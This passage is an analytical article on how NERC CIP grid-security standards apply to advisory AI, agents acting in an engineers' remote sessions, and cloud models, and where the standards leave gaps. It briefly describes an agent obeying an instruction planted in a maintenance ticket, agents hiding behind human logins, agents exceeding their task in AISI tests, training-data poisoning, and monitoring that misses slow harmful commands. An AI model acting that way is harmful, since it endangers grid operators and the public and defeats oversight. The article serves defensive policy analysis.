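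The exception creates a risk, since an intruder on the relays' own network can send a false trip signal that isn't filtered. NERC limited that risk by exempting only the messages, not the relays. A relay that uses a routable protocol still needs an ESP, and an engineer who logs in remotely to change its settings still has to use the Intermediate System. The exception doesn't cover an AI unless it is part of the protection equipment. An agent that takes several seconds to choose a switching action can tolerate the delay a firewall adds.

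### An AI that only advises the control room

The CIP standards contain no rules written for AI. Tom Alrich, a long-time CIP blogger, made this point in February 2026 in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* but added that utilities still can't use AI wherever they like. The table applies the existing duties to three cases at a high-impact control centre. Besides CIP-005, it covers CIP-004 on staff, CIP-010 on changes, CIP-013 on suppliers, and CIP-007 and CIP-015 on monitoring.

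| Duty | AI that only advises | Agent in an engineer's remote session | Cloud model that the supplier updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The data feed out of the ESP needs a documented reason | Covers the engineer's login, but not who acts afterwards | Covers the connection, but not access inside the provider's data centre |
| Staff vetting | Covers the operator who acts on the advice | Covers the engineer; has no equivalent for the agent | Could extend to the provider's staff, whom the utility can hardly vet |
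| Change management | None for the model if it is out of scope | Covers changes the agent makes to a relay, but not changes to the agent | Fits software on the utility's machines, but not a model behind an online interface |
| Supply chain | None for the model if it is out of scope | Covers purchases for the control system; may miss an agent on a laptop | Covers the purchase, but need not include notice of every model update |
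| Monitoring | Covers traffic at the ESP, but not the quality of the advice | Records the engineer as the user | Covers the utility's end only |

Alrich thinks an AI that only advises an authorised operator is outside CIP, because it has no effect on the grid within 15 minutes. This is right for a model that suggests next week's maintenance, but doubtful for one that sorts alarms and shows the operator only the important ones. If that model hides the alarm for an overloaded line, the grid could be harmed within minutes, even though the AI never sent a command. CIP covers systems that monitor the grid as well as those that control it.

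Where the utility installs the AI also matters. An advisory model becomes a "Protected Cyber Asset" if it runs on the same virtualised server as the control software and shares its memory, or if it sits inside the same ESP. It then has to meet many of the same security requirements as the control software, even if its advice would never pass the 15-minute test. A utility that wants few CIP duties for the model therefore has a reason to keep it off that server and outside the ESP, and to send data to it one way, which is also the safer design.

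The utility has to protect information that would help an attacker, such as drawings of the control network. Staff who paste these drawings into a public chatbot could breach CIP-011, the standard on information protection. But no CIP standard limits how often operators may follow bad advice from an AI system.

### An agent in an engineer's remote session

Suppose an engineer logs in from home to change a relay's settings and lets an AI agent on the laptop do the work. The login goes through the Intermediate System with multi-factor authentication, so it satisfies the remote access rules. The agent then has the engineer's permissions, and its actions are logged under the engineer's name.

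The agent might be able to log in without the engineer, because NERC's examples of authentication factors include passwords and digital certificates, and a program can hold both. A hardware token that somebody has to touch would at least prove that a person was there when the session started.

CIP-004 works well for the engineer. The utility checks the person's identity and seven years of criminal history, provides training, and removes remote access within 24 hours of a dismissal. None of this carries over to an agent, which has no criminal record to check and may obey an instruction planted in a maintenance ticket even after passing a training quiz.

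If an agent connects by itself, without an engineer's session, the rules on the Intermediate System and multi-factor authentication would not apply by their terms, because the definition of interactive remote access in force covers access by a person and excludes communication between systems. But the agent's computer could open a breaker within 15 minutes if someone misused it, which would probably make it a BES Cyber Asset, with a perimeter and all the other duties. Perversely, an agent that hides behind an engineer's login avoids nearly all the rules that apply to one openly acting under its own identity.

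Utilities can close this gap themselves by forbidding agents in remote sessions or by giving each agent its own account limited to a few harmless functions.

### Whether an agent could ever count as authorised staff

Alrich was responding to a discussion among several well-known people in grid security, whom he doesn't name. He reports that they were debating how, not whether, to expand CIP so that companies could use AI with covered systems. Some suggested something like treating an AI agent as a person who has passed the background check and training and has full electronic access. In his Energy Central post, Alrich argues that NERC should never rewrite CIP-004 this way.

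He concludes that an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the grid, for two reasons. First, a language model is too complex to audit, so nobody can establish in advance that it will never invent an emergency and disconnect a line. Second, when a model does go wrong, its supplier can add a control against that behaviour but can't be sure the fault won't return in a slightly different form.

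Alrich's requirement of "100% certainty" for the grid is too strict, because no relay, operator or ordinary program provides it. Safety engineers accept a stated failure rate and add further layers of protection. Opponents of a ban on agents could also argue that it would push engineers to use them secretly under their own accounts.

But Alrich is right about CIP-004. Its checks on staff work because a person's past conduct and fear of losing a job help predict how they will behave. That evidence doesn't apply to an AI agent, whose supplier can replace the model overnight, so treating the agent as staff would give it broad access that the checks can't justify. It makes more sense to treat the agent as software, with narrow permissions and a gate that people can test completely. This would allow some of the uses that Alrich rules out.

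### A cloud model that changes after approval

Suppose the control centre uses a cloud model to choose voltage settings, and the supplier improves the model overnight. The grid's equipment then behaves differently, although nobody at the utility has changed a file.

CIP-010 requires the utility to record the approved configuration of each covered system, including its software versions, and to authorise every change. This works for a program on the utility's own server, but a cloud model's decisions can change while the recorded software stays the same. The standard also requires utilities to check that a change hasn't weakened their security controls, but a utility would need its own tests to check that the model still chooses sensible voltages.

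CIP-013 requires a utility to have a plan for managing supplier risks when it buys covered systems, including how suppliers will notify it of security incidents. Replacing an AI model with a better one isn't a security incident, so the utility should ask for a contract that fixes the model version and requires advance notice before the supplier replaces it. FERC has also directed NERC to extend the supply chain rules to more network-connected equipment, though that decision isn't specific to AI.

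For now, this case is mostly hypothetical for the larger systems. In Energy Central's *What cloud risks does CIP need to address*, Alrich explains that cloud providers can't supply the evidence for the more than 100 requirements and parts that apply to high- and medium-impact systems. A utility that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own server avoids much of this difficulty, because it can then record and control the model file's version.

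NERC wants to remove the barrier to cloud use. Its drafters first tried to fit the cloud into the existing standards, but found that this would require too many changes, according to WECC's *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-party Cloud Services* (2026). In August 2025 they decided to write a parallel "100-series" instead. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that a utility would choose between the old and new series for each system. The new series would set security objectives and let the utility decide how to meet them.

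The first drafts cover four standards, including the counterparts of CIP-005 and CIP-013. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026) reports that an informal comment period ran from 8 July to 21 August 2026 and that no standard has been adopted yet. NERC aims to finish the standards by the end of 2027, and FERC would still have to approve them.

The new series could allow cloud AI in grid control before anyone has settled how to check it. An objective such as "protect configurations that affect security" might cover a model update, but a utility might argue that it covers only firewall settings. Morgan Lewis expects utilities to need contract terms on audit rights and transparency about changes, because they would rely partly on the provider to prove compliance.

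### The March 2026 orders and the dates ahead

FERC approved two sets of changes on 19 March 2026. In Order No. 918, FERC (2026) approved CIP-003-11, which strengthens the rules for low-impact systems. Their owners will have to authenticate remote users, protect passwords and other credentials in transit, and detect malicious traffic. FERC's reason was that an attacker could do far more damage by compromising many small sites together than by compromising only one.

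Two members of the public objected to the standard. Tammer Haddad called it a "detection-only approach" and wanted it to require a response, while Michael Ravnitzky wanted response deadlines and barriers to stop intruders from moving between systems. FERC answered that owners already need incident response plans and that NERC was working on guidance. The objection has some force at an unstaffed wind farm, where an alarm at night does little unless somebody is watching. But FERC estimated that the standard as written would cost each of 406 small companies about $34,000, and round-the-clock response would cost much more.

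Order No. 919 approved 11 revised standards, including CIP-005-8, mainly so that utilities can run several virtual machines on shared hardware. Some old equipment can't meet every requirement, and under the existing rules a utility can apply to NERC for an exception. The dispute was over NERC's proposed phrase "per system capability", which would let utilities decide for themselves that a system can't meet a requirement and choose another way to protect it. Utilities welcomed the proposal because the approval process is slow, and some have to apply again when they add an identical device.

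FERC accepted that approvals could delay security improvements, but objected that neither it nor NERC would know how many exceptions utilities were taking, beyond those auditors happened to find. Its compromise drops the approval requirement but directs NERC to write clear criteria, make utilities report their exceptions, and send FERC an annual summary.

In effect, the exception process now fails open, because a utility that used to need permission before taking an exception will now take it and then report it. The risk is limited in CIP-005, where exceptions are available for the remote access rules and some others but not for the duty to deny unneeded traffic. A utility therefore cannot avoid that duty by claiming that its firewall is unable to block the traffic.

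CIP-015 will require utilities to collect data on network traffic inside the perimeter, detect unusual activity and evaluate it. Earlier rules mostly required monitoring at the perimeter's edge. The new monitoring might reveal an agent that changes 40 relays in two minutes under an engineer's name, but it would probably miss one that sends a single harmful command at a normal pace.

| Standard | Main change | Mandatory from |
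|---|---|---|
| CIP-005-8 and the other revised standards in Order No. 919 | Virtual machines, zero trust, the new exception | 1 July 2028 |
| CIP-015-1 | Monitoring inside the perimeter | 1 October 2028 in Ontario |
| CIP-003-11 | Stronger rules for low-impact systems | 1 July 2029 in Ontario |
| 100-series | A separate route for cloud services | No date yet |

The *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, gives the first date, and IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026) gives the Ontario dates. Utilities may adopt the Order No. 919 standards early, and the first of three dates for doing so was 26 November 2026.

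### Where AI ranks in NERC's plans

For its January 2026 roadmap, NERC scored 22 security risks by likelihood, impact and existing protection. Attacks on AI tools ranked 21st with a score of 4.5, while the supply chain ranked first with 10.3. In NERC's example, an attacker poisons training data so that an autonomous voltage system keeps changing transformer settings back and forth until customers lose power. NERC recommended no AI-specific standard. It compared 16 kinds of improved control with the risks and matched only one, a better incident response plan, to this threat.

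The industry survey behind NERC's ranking placed AI 18th, but this low rank is weak evidence that AI is a minor risk. NERC's method gives points for past incidents and known methods of attack, so a new technology starts with a low score. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that the survey dates from July 2025 and drew 88 responses, 43 of which indicated fatigue with the number of risks. NERC also asked only about attackers who target AI, and its list has no entry for an agent that goes beyond its task without any attacker, as agents did in AISI's tests in July 2026.

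The recommendations NERC did make would still help against AI-assisted intruders. It wants multi-factor authentication for remote access to low-impact systems, and a team began work on this in May 2026. It also wants better protection for commands that travel over telephone companies' networks. CIP-012 protects data sent between control centres but not data sent from a control centre to a substation. Many SCADA protocols lack encryption or protection against replayed messages, so someone inside the telephone company's network could alter a command after it leaves the control centre.

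### No check on what a command would do

CIP does not require anyone to check a command's effect on the grid. Under CIP-005, a firewall may pass a command to open a breaker because the control centre's address is on the allowed list and the connection has a documented reason, whether the line is idle or supplying a city. CIP-005 sets no operating envelope, no limit on cumulative changes and no maximum age for a command. Its rules would have let through the commands that intruders sent from operators' workstations in Ukraine in 2015.

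NERC's separate operating standards fill part of the gap by requiring transmission operators to keep the grid within its limits and assess its condition at least every 30 minutes. These assessments cover the grid as a whole, and an agent could send many commands between them. CIP requires plans for restoring computers after an incident, but it does not require drills in which dispatchers work without their AI.

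A utility is free to add its own gate, because CIP standards generally prescribe results and leave the method to the company, as FERC points out. A gate at the perimeter would probably count as an access control system, so the utility would have to restrict who can reach the gate's administration page and be able to cut off the gate supplier's remote connections. CIP would then help protect the gate from tampering, but it wouldn't cover whether the gate's limits were sensible.

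The utility could also state in its documented reason for the AI's connection that the connection exists only to carry voltage changes the gate has approved. An auditor who found the AI sending anything else would then have grounds to ask why it got through the perimeter.
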